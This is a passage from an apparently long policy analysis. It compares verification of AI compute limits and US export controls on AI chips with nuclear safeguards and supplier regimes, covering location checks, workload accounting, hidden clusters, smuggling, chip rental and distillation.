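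| Re-running parts of a training run | Whether the run happened as declared | Research stage | Laboratory analysis of samples |

The registry has the closest nuclear model. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI versions of 24 IAEA tools. The counterpart of a nuclear inventory would be a confidential report of all the hardware in a data center, including its chips, memory, networking and cooling. Krawec rates this as not very feasible because no international body can demand such reports. A public database of company announcements, research papers and chip shipments would be much easier to build because it requires no one's permission.

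Each source of information is more useful when inspectors can compare it with others. The IAEA checks a country's reports against the agency's own inspections and outside information, such as trade data and news. A country that hid chips would have to keep its registry entries consistent with its purchases, its electricity use and whatever its employees might say.

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip returns a reply that only it can produce. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer without extracting its secret key. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would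 need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports mandatory checks, that the company could implement them. Nvidia's own trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has not publicly confirmed Foster's account. The H100 demonstration makes the association's doubts less convincing, but building a system that covers millions of chips would be much harder.

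Inspectors could count chips on site without new technology, and the IAEA's sampling method would work well for chips. If an operator secretly replaced 1,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000 with dummies, testing about 230 chips at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy. Baker estimates that inspections of large data centers would cost roughly as much as nuclear inspections or less, including the disruption to the business.

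Surprise matters less for counting chips than for checking what they are doing. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, lists "periodic" audits as one way to verify where exported chips are. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that predictable audits would give an owner time to move incriminating equipment. An owner could move a few racks of chips this way, but moving a large cluster would be much harder. But an operator can stop a forbidden training run in minutes, so a visit at 24 hours' notice would be nearly useless for catching one.

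### Checking the computation itself

The simplest way to check how chips are used is to look for patterns in their power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that a classifier using these patterns identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and that the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would correctly flag 95 training runs but also flag 495 other jobs. Inspectors would then have to look more closely at hundreds of customers who had done nothing wrong.

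A second method checks a training run that the developer has declared. During the run, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and records which data the model trains on next. An inspector picks two consecutive snapshots, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result matches the later one. To stop the developer from inventing snapshots afterwards, the chips can store a fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if the snapshot does. The developer and the inspector could repeat the training on a separate cluster that both trust. Researchers still have to make this method secure and efficient enough for a treaty.

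Repeating declared runs cannot reveal an undeclared one, so inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. This can work somewhat like nuclear material accounting. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If declared jobs used 6.5 million and the chips were idle for 500,000, 200,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A run of that size is far below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in one American law, but the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would require inspectors to approve it.

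This kind of accounting depends on a reliable meter. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but its makers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to cheat. A more secure option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or the data. The versions Ansari reviewed worked on single AI chips, while a large training run uses thousands.

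The on-chip controls that a treaty would need most are also the least mature tools. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop full versions. It would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centers. If the work began now, the controls would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034.

The chips' protections would not have to be unbreakable. Researchers have repeatedly found ways into the protected areas of ordinary processors, and a government with years of physical access to a chip would probably find more. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that shows signs of tampering, like an IAEA seal, which can't stop anyone from opening a container but makes it hard to do so unnoticed.

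AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for starting without these chips. Inspectors would work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centers, question them and examine the hardware by hand. This would probably expose a very large run at a declared site, since many employees would know about it. But inspectors would need wide access to hardware and research projects, which is what governments and companies will be most reluctant to allow.

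### Hidden clusters

These checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden clusters to be the weakest point of an AI treaty, just as undeclared plants were for the older nuclear system.

Larger clusters of AI chips are easier for an outsider to spot. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which look odd beside a fairly small building. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. The satellite evidence here comes from a single study, in which a classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones.

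Sales records can narrow the search. Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are also traceable, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a secret cluster, although an unknown owner is not necessarily hiding anything.

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government actively tried to conceal it. Even 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about a month. Intelligence agencies can probably find more than researchers who use public information, and an employee might reveal the cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)*, a catalogue of 28 ways to check limits on AI research, treats secret projects as a separate problem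 from the use of declared chips.

Hidden clusters should be hardest to find at the start of a treaty. If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site, hidden clusters could not grow, and existing ones would become outdated. Following chips is easier than following uranium from every mine, because few factories make advanced AI chips.

### Several secrets in one building

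Enrichment plants contain secrets, such as the design of their centrifuges, but countries have accepted cameras and inspectors near the machines. The cameras do not send live pictures out of the plant, and host-country officials may accompany the inspectors. The IAEA reported in 1998 that there had been no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. That is the IAEA's own account, but governments whose secrets had leaked would have had good reason to complain.

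A data center is harder to inspect because different kinds of users share it. Suppose a treaty allows research, customer services and military work in the same cluster but requires the operator to declare large training runs. A detailed record of power and network use would help inspectors find an undeclared run. But it might also reveal things they don't need to know, such as how a company divides a model among its chips, which is a trade secret, or when the air force suddenly needed more computing.

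Inspectors who know what kind of job chips are running often still can't tell whether the work is civilian or military. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that computing power is the most promising input for telling the two apart, yet chips that model the climate can also run simulations for war planning. The problem continues after training, since an intelligence agency can analyse reports with the same language model that a company sells for customer support.

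Hickey suggests that rules on how companies and armed forces deploy their models could help distinguish civilian from military use by making it clearer who uses a system and for what. Hickey also draws on the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles to propose red lines for military competition, more exchange of information, and limits on particular weapon platforms. AI models themselves could help analysts tell civilian from military activity.

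Nuclear negotiators have created such differences deliberately. The START I treaty required different types of missile to have features that made them easy to tell apart. An AI agreement could require armed forces to use separate data centers, or limit the drones that carry an AI system without restricting the software. These rules would be most useful against AI in visible weapons. They would be much less useful against a model that finds flaws in software, because a copy in a civilian data center can do the same work as one on a military site.

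### When better monitoring makes countries share less

Daley gives a detailed example of how monitoring could work between the United States and China. Both countries would require their AI companies, cloud providers and cluster operators to keep records that reveal any tampering. A joint technical office would receive narrow reports from these records and compare them with lists of chips. If the two did not match, the office could ask for limited access to the site. The two countries would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

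Daley expects the difficulties to make one another worse. Suppose the office receives a minute-by-minute record of each cluster's power use. At first its analysts can tell only that a large training run took place. Two years later, a better AI system infers from the same records what kind of model was trained and which days a military customer used the cluster. The country that supplied the records responds by sending only hourly averages. Short jobs are now harder to detect, so the other country becomes more suspicious. Opponents of the agreement in that country cite the missing detail and demand on-site inspectors, who would learn more than the original records revealed.

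A better method would show inspectors only what they need to check compliance with the treaty. In New START inspections, for example, the inspected country opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. A chip that reported only whether a training run had exceeded an agreed size would limit disclosure in a similar way. The detailed records would stay in the data center, so a rival could not learn more from them later with a better AI system.

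This would remove one cause of Daley's loop, but both sides would have to trust the filter. China would be relying on chips designed by American companies, and the United States on chips that Chinese operators had controlled for years. *Verification for International AI Governance (2025)* treats the mutual checking of hardware and code as a separate subject. Nuclear inspectors face a smaller version of the problem. The host country checks that their instruments aren't spying devices, and the inspectors check that nobody has tampered with them. A radiation detector is much easier to examine than an H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

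A filter that reports only runs above an agreed size would also become outdated as training became more efficient, and the countries would have to renegotiate how much it reveals. New START did not have this problem because a better missile design did not change how many warheads an inspector counted.

### Civilian programmes and rivals' arms

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two nuclear verification systems that proposals for AI verification often borrow from as if they were one. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme is really civilian. Arms control treaties let rival countries check each other's compliance with weapons limits. Both systems use inspectors, but countries accept inspection on different terms in each.

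A country under comprehensive IAEA safeguards has promised to have no nuclear weapons, and the IAEA can report it for failing to show that it has kept the promise. The United States and Russia, by contrast, kept thousands of weapons and inspected each other on equal terms. Their treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year, depending on the treaty. A note to *Article VII* of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website compares the monitoring of AI chips with IAEA safeguards on countries without nuclear weapons. But the United States and China never accepted safeguards on those terms. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA checks only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which can withdraw material from its supervision.

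The tools needed depend on whether a government is checking its own companies or a rival state. A government that regulates its own cloud companies can search their offices, question their staff and fine them for lying, so the counters in existing chips, together with the companies' billing records, may be enough. A rival government controls the police, the customs service and the site itself, so checking its compliance requires much more secure hardware. When people disagree about whether AI verification is ready or years away, they often have different cases in mind.

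Panda and McKeon add that politics has hindered nuclear verification more than technology has. They still recommend doing the technical work before an agreement looks likely, and they propose an exchange among experts. Some of this work has begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), written by American, Chinese and other authors, examines how the two countries might verify shared commitments on AI safety.

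### How far the nuclear record justifies optimism

Baker concludes that AI verification could be about as manageable as nuclear verification. This would require researchers to develop secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private information. It would also require governments to create a limited system early, with powers they could expand when the political will appeared. The conclusion covers only training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips.

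The argument is that each likely objection to inspecting chips has a nuclear precedent that was at least as difficult. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centers are or let inspectors near secret equipment, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based and allowed inspectors near warheads. The strongest nuclear inspection systems also grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, later covered every declared nuclear facility, and started looking systematically for secret ones only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program.

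Daley's doubts are about how these problems combine. A government might accept each risk separately but refuse an agreement in which reducing one increases another. The examples that best support Baker involve objects that inspectors can count. Records of computing become more revealing as analysis improves, while a count of the missiles at a base does not become much more so. Baker's optimism is therefore more convincing for the number and location of chips than for their use, at least until attestation works across a whole cluster.

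The first condition is still unmet in 2026, since the secure hardware is years away. There has been more progress on the second. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the government up to a year to require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support on 3 December for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence legislation. Congress intends the act to stop smuggling, and it would not check what anyone computes, but it could give governments and companies experience with large-scale location checks.

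A monitoring system can also start working before its treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. Its monitoring network, planned to have about 300 sensor stations, is already operating and detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. AI monitoring would need more cooperation, because sensors in other countries can detect an underground explosion but not a training run.

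For now, inspectors could verify a complete shutdown of a declared cluster much more easily than limits on its use. They could watch the operator cut the power and then check that it stayed off, without seeing anyone's data. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a shutdown as the reliable last resort if other checks leave too much doubt. The proposals to pace AI development would keep most clusters running for research and customers, so they depend on the checks that are hardest to do without exposing secrets.

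## Can controls on chip sales do what controls on nuclear exports do?

A government can restrict exports without its rival's consent, so it can act years before anyone signs an inspection treaty. The United States has relied heavily on export controls to slow AI development in China. Nuclear suppliers have restricted sales for half a century, and they treat equipment designed for nuclear work much more strictly than ordinary industrial goods that a bomb programme could also use. AI chips do not fit neatly into either group.

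### The nuclear suppliers' two lists

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive that used plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. The group has no treaty or inspectors. Its members agree on guidelines by consensus, and each government applies them through its own export licences.

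The Nuclear Suppliers Group's first list covers nuclear material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, such as reactors and centrifuge parts. Officials call it the trigger list because a sale triggers safeguards. The buyer's government must promise to guard the item, to ask permission before passing it on, and not to use it for nuclear explosives. Since 1992 the members have also required most buyers to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, including material they already had. The five nuclear-armed states that the NPT recognises are exempt.

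The second list also dates from 1992. Iraq had equipped its secret weapons programme partly with machine tools and materials from Western companies, and the supplier countries wanted to control such goods without treating every lathe as nuclear equipment. The list therefore describes the goods by performance. For example, many factories use frequency changers to control the speed of electric motors, but a model that reaches 600 hertz with enough power and precision needs a licence because it could drive a centrifuge. Chip factories also use some of the same pressure gauges as enrichment plants.

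A buyer of goods on the second list states what it will use them for. The exporting government refuses the licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that the goods will go to a bomb programme or to a nuclear site outside safeguards. If a car factory buys machine tools on the list, IAEA inspectors do not visit afterwards to check them.

| | Trigger list | Dual-use list | AI chips under American rules |
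|---|---|---|---|
| What puts an item on the list | Its design for nuclear use | Its performance | Its performance |
| Ordinary customers | Mostly power companies and laboratories | Many industries | Much of the economy |
| Main condition of sale | IAEA safeguards | A credible civilian use | Depends on the chip, the country and the buyer's owner |
| Who checks afterwards | IAEA inspectors | The exporting government, if anyone | The exporting government, if anyone |

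AI chips resemble the goods on the second list, but licensing officers have more trouble judging requests for them. A textile company that asks for centrifuge-grade steel would raise suspicion, but a cloud company that asks for 50,000 AI chips has an obvious commercial reason, even though its commercial models may be what worries the officer.

The two systems also have different targets. Nuclear suppliers mainly try to stop countries without the bomb from getting it. China has had the bomb since 1964 and joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. American chip controls are mainly meant to keep China behind in a technology it already has.

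### Which chips need a licence

The American controls began on 7 October 2022, with a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. It covered advanced chips, the machines that make them, computers that contain them, and other goods destined for Chinese supercomputers. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its processing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips.

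Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, that kept the processing speed but had slower connections. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test. By then Chinese companies had legally bought many of the modified chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

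The rules now measure processing speed as "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works with, because a chip does more operations per second with shorter, less precise numbers. An H200, which is an H100 with more memory, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. From October 2023, exporting a data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China required a licence, which officials would normally refuse.

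In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the American government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials would consider each application on its merits if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads its memory, was below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

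| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sale to a buyer in China from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Normally refused |

The new limit is just above AMD's MI325X, which suggests that officials chose the products first and then set the number. This is normal for a list of industrial goods, but a limit on each chip's speed has a weakness that a limit on enrichment does not, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. Two H200s can do roughly the work of one B200, though they need more electricity and networking. No quantity of reactor fuel will explode like a bomb unless someone enriches it further. For chips, the number sold therefore matters as much as the speed.

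### Conditions on an H200 sale

The January rule caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States, so a company that had shipped a million to American customers could send at most 500,000. The exporter must also certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.

Other conditions deal with misuse. Military customers remain excluded. The buyer must check its own customers' identities and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The exporter must list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than stated in the application.

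These conditions are stricter than those for most goods on the nuclear dual-use list, but the laboratory examines the chips only before export, and no outside checks follow. IAEA safeguards, by contrast, continue for as long as the buyer has the material. Once an H200 is running in Shenzhen, the US government depends on the buyer's records and on US intelligence.

The nuclear guidelines also have no equivalent to the cap on chip sales at half of American sales. A supplier would not sell another country half as much bomb-grade uranium as it held at home. The cap makes sense only if the aim is to stay ahead, and the bureau says it wants to ensure that computing in the destination country does not exceed American capability or supply.

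### What the licences led to

Licensing decisions are normally confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of the figures on 19 November. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. The bureau approved 879,868, about a quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000).

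All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers were added only after the bureau had approved their licences. Companies on the list still serve civilian customers. Tencent runs China's main messaging service, for example, and BYD makes cars. A licensing rule that excludes military users needs a way to classify such companies, and two US government departments classified them differently.

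The approved quantities were large. If Tencent's 150,000 chips were all H200s in one cluster, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 19 days at 40% utilisation. But far fewer chips seem to have arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees the bureau, told Congress in July that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

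Beijing also limited sales of the chips Washington had approved. It let no H200s in until August, and then only a limited number, and companies had to keep most of their American-approved allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). At the 2025 price of an H100, that would buy fewer than 80,000 chips.

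Countries rarely turn down nuclear goods they are allowed to import, but some have insisted on enriching their own uranium, at greater expense, because a foreign supplier could cut them off. China has the same reason to want to make its own chips, and four years of changing American rules have strengthened that reason.

The American rules change so often partly because one government writes them. It can tighten them in weeks, as it did in November, or relax them for a friendly country. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favoured group of countries, so more exports can go there without an individual licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group acts slowly because it needs consensus, but it has also made exceptions. In 2008, under American pressure, it exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all nuclear material, although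 India had never joined the NPT and the group had been formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test.

### Few makers and a very large market

Each dual-use nuclear product has 6 to 59 manufacturers, according to Sastry and colleagues. If one maker of vacuum pumps refuses to sell, a determined buyer can use a front company to try another in a different country. The same approach fails with the machines that print the most advanced chips, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

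Few governments need to cooperate, either, because the companies that dominate the main steps in chipmaking are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. The American foreign direct product rule also requires a licence for certain goods made abroad with American technology, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can need an American licence before it goes to China.

Controlling a chip factory still requires knowing who its customers are. In 2024 analysts took apart an AI processor from the Chinese electronics company Huawei and found a chip made by TSMC, although American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Chip factories must now presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the ways they can show this for chip designers in certain countries, according to Morrison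 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Chip controls are weaker than nuclear ones in that they cover a much larger market. Supplying all the world's power reactors takes roughly 50 million separative work units of enrichment a year, worth about $10 billion at $200 each. Nvidia alone had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia posts $115.8 billion revenue in first quarter since Huang resignation* (2026). At that rate, Nvidia takes in the value of a year's enrichment in about eight days.

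Nuclear exporters have agreed to sell sensitive technology for commercial gain. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a complete fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing, and the next year France agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant. It took years of American pressure to stop the French sale. Chip companies have much more money at stake, and their customers include most large businesses, so broad controls on chip sales meet resistance at home and abroad.

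The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued under the Biden administration in January 2025, would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Chip companies and friendly governments objected, and the Trump administration dropped it four months later. Pressure to loosen controls can also come from inside the government. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Kessler had pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

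### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain because the people who know the totals have strong reasons to hide them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving, but even 10,000 chips are enough to build a substantial computing cluster.

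Court cases give firmer numbers for a small part of the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s (about 5,000 chips at H100 prices) in about seven months. Others in the smuggling network bought chips through intermediaries, and workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with an invented brand's.

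A nuclear supplier could not tolerate losses on this scale, because 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is enough for a bomb. Chip losses are easier to tolerate because those 5,000 chips would need more than a year and a half for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and smugglers rarely deliver them all to one customer. A control that stops 80% of the chips largely succeeds if the aim is to keep a rival from assembling the largest clusters, but it fails if the aim is to keep chips from a small criminal group that wants only to run an existing model.

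The Bureau of Industry and Security has concentrated on the countries it thinks chips travel through. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. Mandatory location checks would help enforce these rules, but Congress has not yet passed a law requiring them.

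### Rented chips

Until November, Chinese companies that could not buy chips could often rent them. A data center in Malaysia that was not Chinese-owned could legally import chips, then sell computing time to customers in Beijing. Border controls did not prevent this because the chips never entered China. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that companies with Chinese parents needed licences wherever they were, but data centers without Chinese parents could still sell computing time to Chinese customers.

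The November rule covers data centers that rent out computing power. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data center that already has its chips needs a licence before it starts providing this service. Data centers that were already providing it before the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

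Morrison Foerster puts the limit at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, at one data center or across several that work as a unit. At 40% utilisation, 760 H200s would take a little over a year to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and more than ten years for 10<sup>26</sup>. The limit therefore rules out frontier training at any one site. A company could assemble more chips by renting just under the limit from each of many unconnected data center operators, but it would have to train across slow links between sites.

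The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and posts people see online, in an attempt to separate harmless from dangerous uses of the same chips. But a company that rents 20,000 exempt chips to a Chinese shopping site for recommendations could let the site train a language model on them overnight. This would be illegal without a licence. Detecting it would require workload checks, which Ansari rates as ready only where the operator cooperates.

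Nuclear suppliers regard an arrangement similar to chip rental as a safeguard. Many countries pay a foreign plant to enrich their uranium and receive reactor fuel. The plant's owner sets the enrichment level, so the customer never has the means to make bomb material. A customer who rents chips, by contrast, decides what to compute and keeps the finished model. Renting still has one advantage over selling, since the supplier can cut the customer off.

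### Chips made in China

A buyer that can neither import nor rent chips can try to make them. Over a decade, domestic production is the most important gap in the controls, because it would end the foreign monopoly rather than evade it. China's engineers can design competitive AI chips, but its factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines. They use older machines and expose the silicon several times to print fine patterns, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

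China was still making few AI chips in 2025. Kessler told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. The following winter's licences covered more than four times as many foreign chips, most of them probably faster than Huawei's. China has since given production a higher priority, and James wrote in August 2026 that domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market and that the H200 had arrived too late. But this does not show that Chinese factories have caught up, because slower domestic chips can take over a market if the government restricts purchases of foreign ones.

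American officials control the equipment used to make chips as well as the chips themselves, much as nuclear suppliers control centrifuge parts as well as uranium. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more chipmaking equipment to the controls, along with the fast memory that AI chips need. Chipmaking machines are much harder to smuggle than chips because they are large, number only a few hundred, and need regular servicing.

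Pakistan's nuclear program shows how much such controls can delay a determined country. In the mid-1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a supplier to a European enrichment company. Pakistan then bought parts from Western firms, one component at a time, but did not produce bomb-grade uranium until the 1980s. A chip factory involves many more suppliers and tighter tolerances than a centrifuge plant, but China has far more engineers and money than Pakistan had.

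### Models that cross borders without a chip

All of these controls are based on the assumption that a country needs chips to get a capable model. It needs far fewer chips if someone else has already trained one. Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, by a common approximation, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. Running the model takes about 2 × N operations for each token it produces.

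Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of data takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Using it to produce a million tokens, enough text for several long novels, takes 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, 45 million times fewer. One H100 working at a tenth of its rated speed could do that arithmetic in just over half an hour, although the model would have to be spread across a few chips to fit in memory.

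Because of this gap, Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to copied weights. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium. The thousandth copy of a model also costs no more to make than the first. At one byte per weight, the model in this example would take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Chips still limit how much anyone can do with a copy of a model. A group with 16 chips might run one copy of a large model and attack one company at a time, while a state with 100,000 chips could run thousands of copies at once. Export controls can keep that gap wide, but they cannot take away the smaller group's copy.

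Model weights can leave a company if it publishes them, as Moonshot promised to do with Kimi K3, or if someone steals them. Export licences for chips do not affect the decision to publish. The November 2026 rule removed the diffusion rule's export category for privately held weights, but the June directive against two of Anthropic's models shows that the government can still restrict a particular model, at least when the developer controls access to it.

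A third method, distillation, copies a model's abilities without copying its file. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. When DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it also released six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. This training made the small models much better at mathematics and programming, and it used a tiny fraction of the computing that went into R1. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but a competitor can collect answers through an ordinary customer account.

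A distilled model usually performs worse than its teacher on tasks its training examples don't cover, and the developer needs a decent model to start from, so distillation is more likely to narrow a gap in capability than to close it. Companies can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are and looking for accounts that request unusually large numbers of answers. Export officials can do little about it, because only text crosses the border.

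### Is delay worth having?

Horowitz and Kahn conclude from leaks like these that AI has no input that could support an export cartel. They describe nuclear non-proliferation as essentially such a cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. They cite reports of large-scale chip smuggling and argue that the controls themselves create an incentive to find substitutes. They add that if freely available models are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, states will have less reason to stockpile controlled chips.

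Nuclear controls did not meet the standard this argument sets either. Pakistan still got its centrifuges and Iraq its machine tools, but suppliers' controls made bomb programmes slower, more expensive and easier to notice, which gave other governments time to act. Horowitz and Kahn themselves accept that export controls create a "window of time" before competitors catch up. They object to treating that window as a permanent barrier.

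How long the window lasts depends on how much computing the controls take away and how fast algorithms improve. Suppose efficiency triples each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, and a country has only 1/k as much computing as its rival. If it learns the new algorithms as soon as they appear, it can train a model as good as its rival's present one after log(k) / log(3) years:

| Shortfall in computing | Delay |
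|---|---|
| 3 times less | 1 year |
| 10 times less | 2.1 years |
| 30 times less | 3.1 years |

These delays are short compared with the decade or so that export controls can add to a centrifuge programme. But each is a delay in reaching one level of capability, and the leader will have advanced by then, so a country could stay two years behind indefinitely. Distillation and published weights would shorten the delay, while a shortage of chips for running models would lengthen it in practice.

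Two years could be very useful to someone with a plan for them. A company whose new model finds thousands of software flaws could use the time to get the flaws fixed before a rival's model finds them. The time would be of little use if everyone spent it racing to build the next model. Horowitz and Kahn similarly say that the real policy question is what to do with the time.

### Treating chips like enriched uranium

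The most explicit proposal to copy nuclear export controls is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It proposes "compute security", whose goal is "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

Every seller of high-end AI chips would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported each resale or move. More enforcement officers would visit data centers, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm between visits that the chips were still there. Officials would also verify that obsolete chips were destroyed so that nobody could resell them. Updated firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could shut a chip down if someone moved it across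 a forbidden border.

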